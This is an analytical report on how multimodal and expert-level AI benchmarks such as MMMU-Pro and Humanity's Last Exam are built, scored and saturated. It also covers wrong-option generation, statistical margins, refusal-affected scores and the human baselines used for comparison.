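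Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested newer models on what they describe as the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, leaving out the images without telling the models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still answered 829, 858 and 772 of the 1,730 questions correctly, or 45% to 50%, about twice the chance level. Models in this situation often described the missing picture as if they had seen it. GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess, so the usual test for text-only shortcuts may miss some.

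Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of the three models had answered without the image, which left 428. On these, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with images fell to 72.8%, from 81.0% on the full set, and GPT-5.1's fell to 67.1%, from 76.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68% and moved ahead of GPT-5.1.

Filtering out three quarters of MMMU-Pro doesn't show that all of those questions are unsound. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on about 58% of the questions ($1 - 0.75^3$), so guessing alone would reduce the set to about 730. Models may also have memorised some answers because they were published, which isn't a flaw in the questions. Asadi and colleagues advise using the reduced set only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

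Newer exams differ in how much they depend on their images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam, Gemini 3 Flash scored 45% with images and 20% without. Commercial models tested on *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese exam, averaged 51% without the visual material, twice the chance level.

Using AI to add answer options may also create a new shortcut. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra options for MMLU-Pro, and there the model reached 41%, where chance is 10%. The AI-written options apparently differ from the correct ones in ways a model can learn.

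Their figure for MMMU-Pro is 51%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They pooled the typed and vision versions, which contain the same questions, and split the data at random into training and test halves. Unless they kept both copies of each question in the same half, about half of the test questions also appeared in training. A model that memorised the answers to those questions and guessed on the rest would score about 56%.

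### AutoConverter: wrong options modelled on mistakes

A more systematic way to write wrong options is to start from mistakes a student might make. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* by Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) introduces AutoConverter, a set of cooperating GPT-4o agents that do this. Five agents propose options based on misunderstood concepts, misread images, faulty reasoning, data-processing errors and biases in the question. Another agent criticises the proposals, the first five revise them, and a selector picks the three that seem hardest.

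One MathVista question gives the two shorter sides of a right triangle inside a circle, 8 and 15 inches, and asks for the circle's radius. The longest side is the diameter, 17 inches, so the radius is 8.5. The wrong options AutoConverter generates include 23, for someone who adds the two sides; 17, for someone who confuses the diameter with the radius; and 9.5, for someone who divides 17 by 2 incorrectly.

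A tempting option may also be correct, so a checking agent rates from 1 to 5 its confidence that the question has only one correct answer. If the rating is below 4, another agent rewrites the options, up to three times. Six PhD students reviewed 2,400 of the resulting questions and judged 95% of those rated 5 to be correct, compared with 84% of those rated 4 and 51% of those rated 1.

Zhang, Su and colleagues tested several kinds of wrong options on MMMU questions with four small models.

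| Source of wrong options | Models' average accuracy (%) | Checker's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 41.8 | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o with a one-sentence prompt | 46.0 | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter | 40.7 | 4.69 |
| AutoConverter without rewriting | 37.8 | 4.28 |

AutoConverter's options were about as hard as the originals. Two of the four models did slightly better on them and two did worse. In the last row, where nobody corrected the doubtful options, the questions looked 3 points harder. Some of that difference probably came from ambiguous options.

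The team then used AutoConverter to turn 20 older datasets into VMCBench, a benchmark of 9,018 questions. People reviewed every question rated below 5, but only 1,101 of the 8,151 rated 5. If 5% of the unreviewed ones are faulty too, the benchmark still contains about 350 faulty questions. The reviewers traced 59% of the errors they found to the original datasets' answers, which AutoConverter doesn't change.

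Results for a stronger model show the same risk on a larger scale. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), a text-only exam, doubles the number of options from five to ten by borrowing new ones. GPT-6 Astra answered 919 of 981 questions correctly with five options and 815 with ten. The guessing formula predicts a drop of less than 1 percentage point, but accuracy fell by 10.6 points. The model chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions that it got right only with five options.

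Some of those options may be clever distractors, but others are probably correct. If a question asks which city is not in Turkey, for example, a borrowed option such as "Paris" is a correct answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% on most of the ten-option questions but only 63% on those that a rough rule identified as negatively worded.

The difficulty of the wrong options can matter much more than their number. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), raising the number of options from 4 to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1 point when the wrong options were easy to reject and by 13 points when they covered the full range of difficulty.

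### MMEvalPro: checking the steps behind an answer

People can also make a question harder without changing its options, by asking about the steps that lead to the answer. For *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), graduate students added two multiple-choice questions to each original. The perception question asks about something the solver has to see in the image, and the knowledge question asks about a fact or rule the solver needs. Two checkers who hadn't written the questions reviewed each set of three.

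The originals come from MMMU, MathVista and ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions. Huang and colleagues report 2,138 sets, or 6,414 questions, though their counts for the three sources total only 2,068 sets. Under their main measure, Genuine Accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers all three questions in a set correctly. With four options per question, the chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 64.

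The requirement widened the gap between graduate students and the best models of 2024 from 5.1 to 31.7 percentage points. On the original questions, the students averaged 72.7% and the best model 67.6%. On complete sets, the students averaged 62.9% and the best model 31.2%.

| MMMU questions (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without images | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question correct | 54.9 | 46.1 | 49.2 |
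| Perception question correct | 63.1 | 38.8 | 80.7 |
| Perception correct when original correct | 63.3 | 41.5 | 93.6 |
| Knowledge question correct | 55.2 | 43.2 | 69.4 |
| Knowledge correct when original correct | 56.5 | 41.5 | 80.7 |
| All three correct | 25.1 | 8.7 | 38.1 |

When students solved the original question, they were much more likely to get the supporting questions right, but for GPT-4o, solving the original made almost no difference. Its correct answers to the original questions were therefore poor evidence that it had read the image properly or knew the relevant rule.

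A more charitable explanation for some of these cases is that the solver may have used a different method from the one the annotators had in mind, so a supporting question tested something the solver didn't need. Students missed a fifth of the knowledge questions after solving the original. But on a geometry question that Huang and colleagues print, GPT-4o used a formula in its solution and then failed to recognise the same formula in the knowledge question.

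### Expertise, format and the old labels

Of all these changes, options based on real mistakes and questions about intermediate steps are the most likely to test expertise. A mechanical engineer should be able to reject a diameter that comes from a faulty formula. Reading a question from a photograph is a useful skill, but it isn't engineering knowledge. Because half of the official MMMU-Pro score comes from the vision version, a model can improve its score considerably by handling screenshots better.

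MMMU-Pro's questions still carry MMMU's difficulty labels. EvalScope's sample record, an accounting question, is labelled "Hard", and *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) confirms that both the four- and ten-option versions include the label. The field is called "topic difficulty", and it may be as valid a judgement of the topic as it was in MMMU. Yue, Zheng and colleagues maintain that the core content and difficulty of the questions haven't changed.

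The difficulty labels need to be checked again as a guide to scores on MMMU-Pro. By the earlier estimate, GPT-4V could answer about 69% of MMMU's easy questions and 10% of the hard ones without guessing. If it guessed at random on the rest, it would score 77% and 33% with four options, and 72% and 19% with ten. The gap between the tiers would grow from 44 points to 53 even if the questions were otherwise the same, so a larger gap on MMMU-Pro would not show that a model had become worse at hard material.

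Other changes could alter the order of difficulty. An easy question about a definition becomes harder if one of the new options is nearly synonymous with the answer, and a small font in a photograph can make a model miss easy and hard questions alike. The filter may also have removed more questions from one tier than from another. Yue, Zheng and colleagues break down some results by discipline but not by tier. The released files include the tier labels, so anyone with a model's answers to the different versions could check whether each change preserves the order of difficulty.

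## How scores reach the ceiling

MMMU-Pro made MMMU's questions harder in 2024, but models' scores soon recovered. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 64% with four answer options, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 87.5% in November 2025. By September 2026 the best score was only three points higher. Models can still improve on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), though probably by less than their scores suggest.

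### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

Vals AI produced the longest series of results from a single tester, running 93 models on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. It has since archived the test as saturated and stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, still runs it on new models. Its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* showed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon tied at 89% in November 2026. Its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers only the 2,158 HLE questions without images.

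The dates in the table are those of the model's release or of the score's publication.

| Exam | Date | Model | Score (%) | Conditions | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Oct 2023 | GPT-4V | 49.9 | 1,000 public items | Lu and colleagues |
| MMMU | Nov 2023 | GPT-4V | 56.8 | Validation set | Yue and colleagues |
| MMMU | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 69.1 | Validation set | OpenAI |
| MMMU-Pro | Sept 2024 | GPT-4o | 51.9 | Official score, two formats | Yue and colleagues |
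| MMMU-Pro | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 64.0 | Four options | Vals AI |
| MMMU-Pro | Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3 | Four options | Vals AI |
| MMMU-Pro | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | Four options | Vals AI |
| MMMU-Pro | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3 | Four options | Vals AI |
| MMMU-Pro | By Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.6 | Four options | Vals AI |
| MMMU-Pro | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra; Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 | Separate series | Artificial Analysis |
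| HLE | Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | Full exam, no tools | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE | Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4 | Text only, no tools | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | Text only, original key | Zhai and colleagues |
| HLE | First half of 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | No tools | Anthropic |
| HLE | First half of 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7 | With tools | Anthropic |
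| HLE | Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5 | Text only | Artificial Analysis |

Artificial Analysis does not currently list the original MMMU or MathVista among its evaluations, so the recent history of these image-based exams is mostly that of MMMU-Pro.

Rows from different testers can't be joined into one curve. The rise on MMMU-Pro from GPT-4o's official 51.9% to Claude Fable 5.1's 90.6% includes about 12 points that come from the change of format. The drop from 90.6% to 89% in the autumn of 2026 is between figures from different companies, so it doesn't mean that models got worse.

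In Vals AI's series, scores rose by 23.5 points in the 15 months to November 2025 and by 3.1 points in the next ten months. The slowdown is smaller when measured by error rate, which fell by about two thirds in the first period and by a quarter in the second.

When Phan and colleagues released the first version of HLE, with 3,000 questions, in January 2025, they thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest 2025 model in the HLE-Verified results, scored below 50% even with the revised answer key. Mythos Preview passed 50% without tools in the first half of 2026. The forecast was therefore early by about half a year or less for models without tools, which is good given that most models had scored below 10% on the exam.

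### Tools, refusals and effort settings

The launch scores on HLE, the exam Phan and colleagues built, came from models without tools, but many later scores come from models with them. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference of about 200 questions. In the second configuration, it could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also work through up to 3 million tokens on a question, with software condensing the accumulated text every 50,000 tokens.

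Because HLE's answers are online, a model with web access could copy them. The testers blocked known sources that discuss HLE. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer on such a site, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. A model could still find the research paper behind a question. The 7.9-point gain also doesn't separate questions that needed a fact from questions that needed a long calculation.

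Leaving out the 342 questions with images matters less. They make up 14% of HLE, so a model that scores 10 points lower on them than on the rest will score only 1.4 points lower on the full exam than on the text-only version.

Safety rules are a newer complication. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with extra guardrails, including some for biology and chemistry. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in June, a fallback mechanism passed flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the company's main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from HLE. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and scored 53%. If every refusal counted as a failure, Fable 5 was right on 58% of the questions it answered. If Opus 4.8 took over the refused questions and got half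 of them right, Fable 5 was right on about 53% of those it answered itself. A leaderboard score like this may therefore describe either one model with a refusal policy or two models working together.

Published HLE scores for Fable 5 therefore vary. Artificial Analysis listed it at 55.5% in August, with the fallback on. A review by CodingFleet gives 56.8% without tools, but that is exactly Mythos Preview's score and may have been copied from it.

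Scores also depend on how long a model reasons. In Vals AI's results, turning on extended reasoning added 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 3.8 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 9.4 for Grok 4 Fast. But Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower on a coding test at its maximum effort setting than at the one below. The two leaders on Artificial Analysis's MMMU-Pro list ran at different settings, GPT-6.2 Astra on "Max" and Gemini 4 Carbon on "Medium".

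Even one tester's settings can change over time. Vals AI's description of its MMMU-Pro test specifies a temperature of 0, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, and a limit of 8,192 output tokens, or 16,384 for reasoning models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a temperature of 1 and a limit of 128,000 tokens. Some of the low scores look like technical failures. Qwen 3.5 Plus got 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash got 81.9%. Qwen 3.5 Plus averaged 7,550 tokens per question, so the limit may have cut off many of its answers before the final line.

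### When a lead means nothing

Any exam is a sample of the questions that its builders could have asked. For a score $s$ on $n$ questions, the standard error and the 95% margin are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96 \times SE$$

A score of 89% on MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions has a standard error of 0.75 points and a 95% margin of error of 1.5 points. Vals AI prints "±0.74" next to Fable 5's 89.31%. That matches one standard error, so the 95% margin is about twice as wide.

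The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin for the difference is about 2.1 points at this level. Claude Fable 5.1 leads each of the next five models on Vals AI's list by less than that. The first model clearly behind it is Gemini 3.6 Flash, in seventh place.

The top 12 models on that list lie within 2.6 points of one another. If 12 models all had a true accuracy of 89% and independent errors, luck alone would typically spread their scores over about 2.4 points, and the luckiest would score about 90.2%. The group includes Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $0.75, and the exam can't reliably distinguish between them.

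The independence assumption is too pessimistic, though, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. What matters is the number of questions on which two models differ. If only the first model solves $b$ questions and only the second solves $c$, the standard error of their difference is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 31 more questions than sixth-place GPT-5.6 Sol. If their errors were independent, the two models would differ on about 320 questions, and the lead would be 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. If they share most of their failures and differ on only 100 questions, the same lead is 3.1 standard errors and almost certainly real. Publishing each model's answers, rather than only totals, would show which case applies at no extra cost.

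HLE separates some models that score almost the same on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are one question apart on MMMU-Pro, at 88.27% and 88.21%. In CodingFleet's table of HLE scores without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 44.4% and GPT-5.5 has 41.4%, a gap of about 75 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest MMMU-Pro score of the three, 86.6%, but the highest HLE score, 49.8%. The HLE gaps between these models are all larger than the 2.7-point margin of error for a difference on 2,500 questions. But at the top of the August leaderboard, Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by only 0.6 points, well within that margin.

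### When the remaining failures are faulty questions

More questions reduce the effect of luck, but they can't fix wrong answer keys. As models improve, they run out of sound questions to fail, so faulty ones make up a growing share of their errors. If $C$ is the highest score a perfect solver could get and $S$ is a model's score, the share of its failures that no improvement could remove is roughly

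$$\frac{1-C}{1-S}$$

This assumes the model matches wrong answer keys no more often than a perfect solver would. The table uses a ceiling of 95% for MMMU-Pro, which is illustrative, and 85% for HLE, which is based on the organisers' estimate of disputed answers.

| Exam and model | Score (%) | Assumed ceiling (%) | Failures that are unavoidable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o | 64.0 | 95 | 14 |
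| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 95 | 40 |
| MMMU-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.6 | 95 | 53 |
| HLE, o1 | 8.0 | 85 | 16 |
| HLE, Mythos Preview without tools | 56.8 | 85 | 35 |
| HLE, Mythos Preview with tools | 64.7 | 85 | 42 |

The HLE figures depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. As the ceiling rises across its plausible range, from 74% to 92%, the unavoidable share of the points that Mythos Preview with tools misses falls from 74% to 23%. At the lower ceiling, the model is within ten points of the best possible score, although it appears to leave a third of the exam unsolved.

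Faulty questions also make progress harder to see. With a ceiling of 95%, Claude Fable 5.1 has 4.4 points of genuine errors left on MMMU-Pro. Eliminating half of them would be a large improvement, but it would raise a successor's score by only 2.2 points, to 92.8%, which is barely more than the margin for a difference between two models. A model that had memorised the published answers, including the wrong ones, could score higher than both.

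### What 60 benchmarks have in common

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on why some exams saturate and others don't. The researchers studied 60 text benchmarks, including HLE, and excluded multimodal ones. They drew most of the sample from 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, keeping those that appeared in at least five reports and met other criteria, such as having an up-to-date leaderboard. They added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and method of construction, and a second person reviewed each record.

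Their measure of saturation compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues consider an index of 0.7 or above high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. HLE's index was 0.22 because its top five models were spread over 11.4 points.

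The formula divides by the square root of $n$, where the usual standard error divides by $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, but it treats HLE's 2,500 questions as if there were 50. For MMMU-Pro, Vals AI's top five scores give an index of 0.94 ("very high" saturation), but with the usual standard error it would be 0.07 ("low"). When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their own sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

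The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where models are tied near the ceiling, from stagnation, where they are tied at any level. They admit the two are hard to tell apart in practice because reliable estimates of the ceiling are rare.

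Here is what they found for each feature:

| Feature | Finding | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% saturated among benchmarks up to two years old, 55% among those over five | The trend is not statistically significant on its own |
| Size | Larger exams less saturated | The index falls with size by construction |
| Expert-made questions | Less saturated than others of similar age | Experts may also write harder questions |
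| Crowdsourced questions | More saturated | These benchmarks are older |
| Machine-made questions | Low saturation so far | These benchmarks are recent |
| Hidden test answers | No meaningful difference | Only 4 of the 60 are private |
| Open or multiple-choice answers | No meaningful difference | Formats differ in other ways |
| Templates | No significant difference | Only 14 benchmarks use them |

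The advantage the study finds for larger exams follows partly from how it calculates its index. When the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, the index is 0.91 for an exam with 500 questions and 0.67 for one with 8,000. Larger exams do measure small gaps more precisely, but the study was bound to find some advantage for them.

Akhtar and colleagues hypothesised that public benchmarks saturate faster than those with hidden answers. They reject this, but four private benchmarks are too few to rule it out. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for such benchmarks could be from about 7% to 93%. It is safer to conclude that hiding the answers doesn't guarantee a benchmark will stay unsaturated, since models can improve at the skills an exam tests without ever seeing its answers. Hidden questions can still reveal overfitting, and Scale Labs uses HLE's private set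 for this purpose.

In the study, expert-made benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the top models after years of use. But nobody assigned experts or crowd workers to benchmarks at random, and a team that pays experts usually wants a hard exam and may also spend more on checking it. The study doesn't show whether the same questions would have lasted as long if crowd workers had written them.

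The study also includes each benchmark only once, with the scores available at the time, so its comparison of young and old exams is between different exams. To show that ageing causes saturation, researchers would have to follow the same leaderboards over the years. The selection rule may also hide some of the effect of age. Developers tend to drop an exam once it stops separating their models, so an exam that saturated quickly was less likely to appear in five reports. The study's strongest evidence is that two simple safeguards, open-ended answers and regular updates, haven't reliably prevented ties at the top.

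### How difficulty tiers could help

Among other remedies, Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting scores for subgroups of questions, refreshing the questions and deciding in advance when to retire an exam. Difficulty tiers offer a way to do all three, though they have drawbacks.

Reporting the hard tier alone could reveal differences between models that score the same on easier questions. In an invented example, models C and D both correctly answer 97% of MMMU's easy test questions and 92% of the medium ones, but C gets 80% of the hard ones and D gets 84%.

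| Questions counted | Number | Model C (%) | Model D (%) | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 10,500 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Medium and hard | 7,554 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Hard only | 2,637 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Hard only, validation set | 243 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The hard tier gives the clearest result here because the whole difference is in that tier. If D were instead one point better on every tier, the gap would be 2.5 standard errors on the whole test set and 0.9 on the hard questions. A separate hard score is therefore a useful addition to the total but a poor replacement for it.

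The last row shows how a small sample makes scores less precise. If 27% of the 900 validation questions are hard, a score of 80% on those 243 has a margin of error of 5 points, so a four-point lead could be due to chance. The test set has enough hard questions, and anyone can now score them because the MMMU team has released the answers. In either set, the hard score depends on accurate difficulty labels, which nobody has checked against current models' results. If faulty questions are more common in the hard tier, its ceiling is also lower.

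Retiring easy questions makes an exam look less saturated but barely improves its ability to separate strong models. In the example, dropping them lowers C's score from 90.4% to 87.8%, but D's lead grows only from 2.5 to 2.7 standard errors. Both models nearly always got those questions right, so the questions added little information and little noise. The main benefit is that the exam takes less computing to run, since it has 28% fewer questions. However, it loses its most useful questions for weak models, and its new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

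Artificial Analysis has gone further with HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 HLE questions, divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. Images accompany 272 of them, about twice the share in the full exam. Because the set is smaller, the 95% margin of error at a score of 50% is 3.1 points, up from 2.0 for the full exam. A model's score may also change because the questions are better, a larger share have images or the balance of subjects is different, so HLE-Diamond scores can't be added to the series of HLE scores that began with o1's 8%.

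Adding a new top tier keeps the old questions and restores room for improvement. But very hard questions are expensive to write and check, so new tiers tend to be small. With 40 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The new questions may also be harder for people but not for models, as FrontierMath's top tier suggests. Selecting questions that current models fail would bring in more wrong answer keys. Averaging the new tier into the total would lower every later score, so the new tier needs a separate score.

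All three changes are easier to interpret if testers run some older models on the new version and some new models on the old one. Without that overlap, the series of scores stops. Vals AI's list ends before Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so readers can't use it to compare that model with GPT-4o or even Claude Fable 5.1.

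## Human baselines and what a score says about expert ability

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU. That is higher than any human score Yue and colleagues recorded on the exam, so it is fair to call the result above human level in a literal sense. But the people whose scores serve as human baselines differ as much as the exams do, and HLE has no human score for comparison.

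### Who the humans were

| | MMMU | MathVista | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 90 college seniors, three per subject | Online workers with at least a high-school diploma | None |
| Questions per person | 30, all in the student's own subject | 5 | – |
| Conditions | Textbooks allowed, internet searches forbidden | 20 minutes | – |
| Human score (%) | 76.2 (worst), 82.6 (middle), 88.6 (best) | 60.3 | – |

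The 88.6% that Yue and colleagues attribute to the best human expert isn't one student's score. Each student answered 30 questions, and no number of correct answers out of 30 gives 88.6%. All three MMMU figures fit a total of 900 answers. Yue and colleagues probably combined the results of the best student in each of the 30 subjects to get 88.6%, and did the same with the middle and worst students for the other two figures, though the paper doesn't explain this.

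If so, luck could account for nearly all of the spread. Suppose the three students in each subject were equally good and had an 82.5% chance of answering any question correctly. The standard error of a score on 30 questions would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.825 \times 0.175}{30}} \approx 6.9\ \text{points}$$

The best of three such scores is on average 0.85 standard errors above the mean, and the worst is equally far below it. Luck alone would therefore give scores of about 76.6%, 82.5% and 88.4%, almost exactly the published figures. Real questions vary in difficulty, which somewhat reduces the spread due to luck, so some students were probably better than others. Still, the average of 82.5% is a fairer human baseline than the best score of 88.6%.

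Neither figure gives the score of a skilled adult at the 90th percentile, the level that defines Expert AGI. The best of three people chosen at random from a group ranks, on average, at the group's 75th percentile, and the group here consisted of students, not practising doctors or engineers.

Lu and colleagues recruited crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk for MathVista's human baseline. The workers needed a satisfactory record and had to pass some qualifying examples, but they didn't need any training in mathematics, and they had about four minutes per question. In 2023, GPT-4V was 10.4 points behind them overall but already ahead on questions involving algebra, tables and graphs of functions. Its lead in algebra was over crowd workers with limited time, so it doesn't show that the model was better than a mathematician.

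Other groups have scored much lower on questions from the same two benchmarks. Graduate students got 49.2% on the MMMU questions in MMEvalPro, and crowd workers in the M3IRT experiments got 23% on MathVista questions. The question selections also differed, but the "human level" on a benchmark can vary by more than 30 points depending on who takes it and how.

### Why no single expert could pass HLE

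Phan and colleagues describe a gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but they report scores only for models. The nearly 1,000 contributors could presumably answer the questions they had written, about two and a half public questions each. Together they would score close to the exam's ceiling, though most of them would fail badly if they took it alone.

One published sample question asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. Another concerns a chain of ring-forming chemical reactions, and a third concerns a random process on the edges of a graph. Few people could even follow all three questions, let alone answer them.

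A mathematician who solved every math question in HLE, 41% of the exam, and guessed on the multiple-choice questions in other subjects would score about 44%. This assumes that multiple-choice questions are spread evenly across subjects, in which case guessing adds nearly 3 points. A specialist who did the same in a subject with 1% of the questions would score about 6%. Claude Mythos Preview's 56.8% without tools is more than any mathematician with no other expertise could expect to get, but we can't tell from it whether the model is better than that mathematician at mathematics.

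A proper baseline for HLE would need specialists in every subject, answering questions they hadn't written, under the same conditions. It would measure the panel's combined performance, so a model could score lower than the panel but higher than any single member on the whole exam. Scores by subject would be more useful than the total for comparing models with human experts.

### From an exam score to expert ability

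Even a fair comparison with experts on an exam is only a comparison on an exam. To conclude that a high-scoring model has expert ability, we have to assume that:

- the questions are a fair sample of the field
- correct answers come from the knowledge and reasoning that the questions are meant to test
- that knowledge and reasoning carry over to an expert's work.

We rarely examine the assumptions behind a human graduate's exam score, because we know from experience what else people who pass a physics exam can usually do. Models learn differently, so a model that does well on the exam may not have those other abilities.

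Questions that must be easy to mark can test only some expert abilities. For HLE, Phan and colleagues required short answers and prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. MMMU is almost entirely multiple-choice. A historian's argument or an engineer's design review wouldn't fit either exam. HLE also excludes content related to weapons of mass destruction. This is sensible for a public dataset, but it makes a high HLE score only indirect evidence about one of the dangers policymakers most want to assess.

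The assumption about knowledge and reasoning is partly false for MMMU, because models can answer many of its questions without the images. This matters less if the image was unnecessary and the model knew the subject, but more if the job involves images that nobody has described in words, as a radiologist's does.

Yue and colleagues argue that a strong MMMU score is necessary but not sufficient for Expert AGI, so a low score counts against a model, but a high score doesn't establish that it is Expert AGI. This requirement makes sense only for an AI that is supposed to be expert in many fields, since an excellent radiologist would probably fail the accounting questions. Phan and colleagues also don't take a high HLE score alone as a sign of autonomous research ability. They think HLE may be the last academic exam that models need, but "far from the last benchmark for AI".

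### What GPT-4V's mistakes were about

A model's mistakes can show which abilities are missing. In the 2023 review of 150 GPT-4V errors on MMMU, experts attributed 35% to perception, 29% to lack of knowledge and 26% to reasoning. The first two figures depend on how the experts separated perception from knowledge. They called an error perceptual if the model misidentified something anyone could see, such as the left-to-right order of pictures, and a lack of knowledge if it identified what was in the picture but lacked the knowledge of the field to interpret it. In one computer science question, GPT-4V identified the double circles in a diagram of a simple computing machine but failed to interpret them as the states in which the machine accepts its input.

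With only 150 errors in the sample, the 35% share for perceptual errors has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the order of the three causes is uncertain. Perceptual errors, which a student with textbooks would seldom make, still appear to have been a substantial problem. GPT-4V got 44% of the test questions wrong, so if the sample is representative, it missed about 15% of all the questions because of perception.

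This analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because current models get far fewer MMMU questions wrong. The closest recent counterpart comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied errors by Gemini 3 Pro on a test of basic vision. They describe four types of failure without counting them:

- The model misses fine detail, such as the exact outline of a puzzle piece.
- It loses track of a line where the line crosses others.
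- It can't picture a three-dimensional object from another angle.
- It misses the rule behind a sequence of shapes, for instance by following the colours when the structure is what changes.

None of these failures comes from a lack of academic knowledge. In one example, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

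### Easy for people, hard for models

Chen and colleagues built BabyVision to test whether models that do well on expert exams also have the visual skills of young children. They took about 100 example images from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar ones. Annotators wrote the questions and explained how to solve them. Two experts independently checked each question, which was kept only if both agreed with the answer and the reasoning. The final set has 388 questions of 22 types, and 65% of the questions have no answer options.

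Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered every question. The models date from late 2025, and each score is an average of three runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar shapes apart | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Understanding space | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
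| Recognising patterns | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
| All questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
| Counting 3D blocks (one of the 22 types) | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |

The comparison with children rests on much weaker evidence than the one with adults. Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from a single school population, took a version with only 20 questions during a 45-minute class. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds and about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds, a difference of about four questions.

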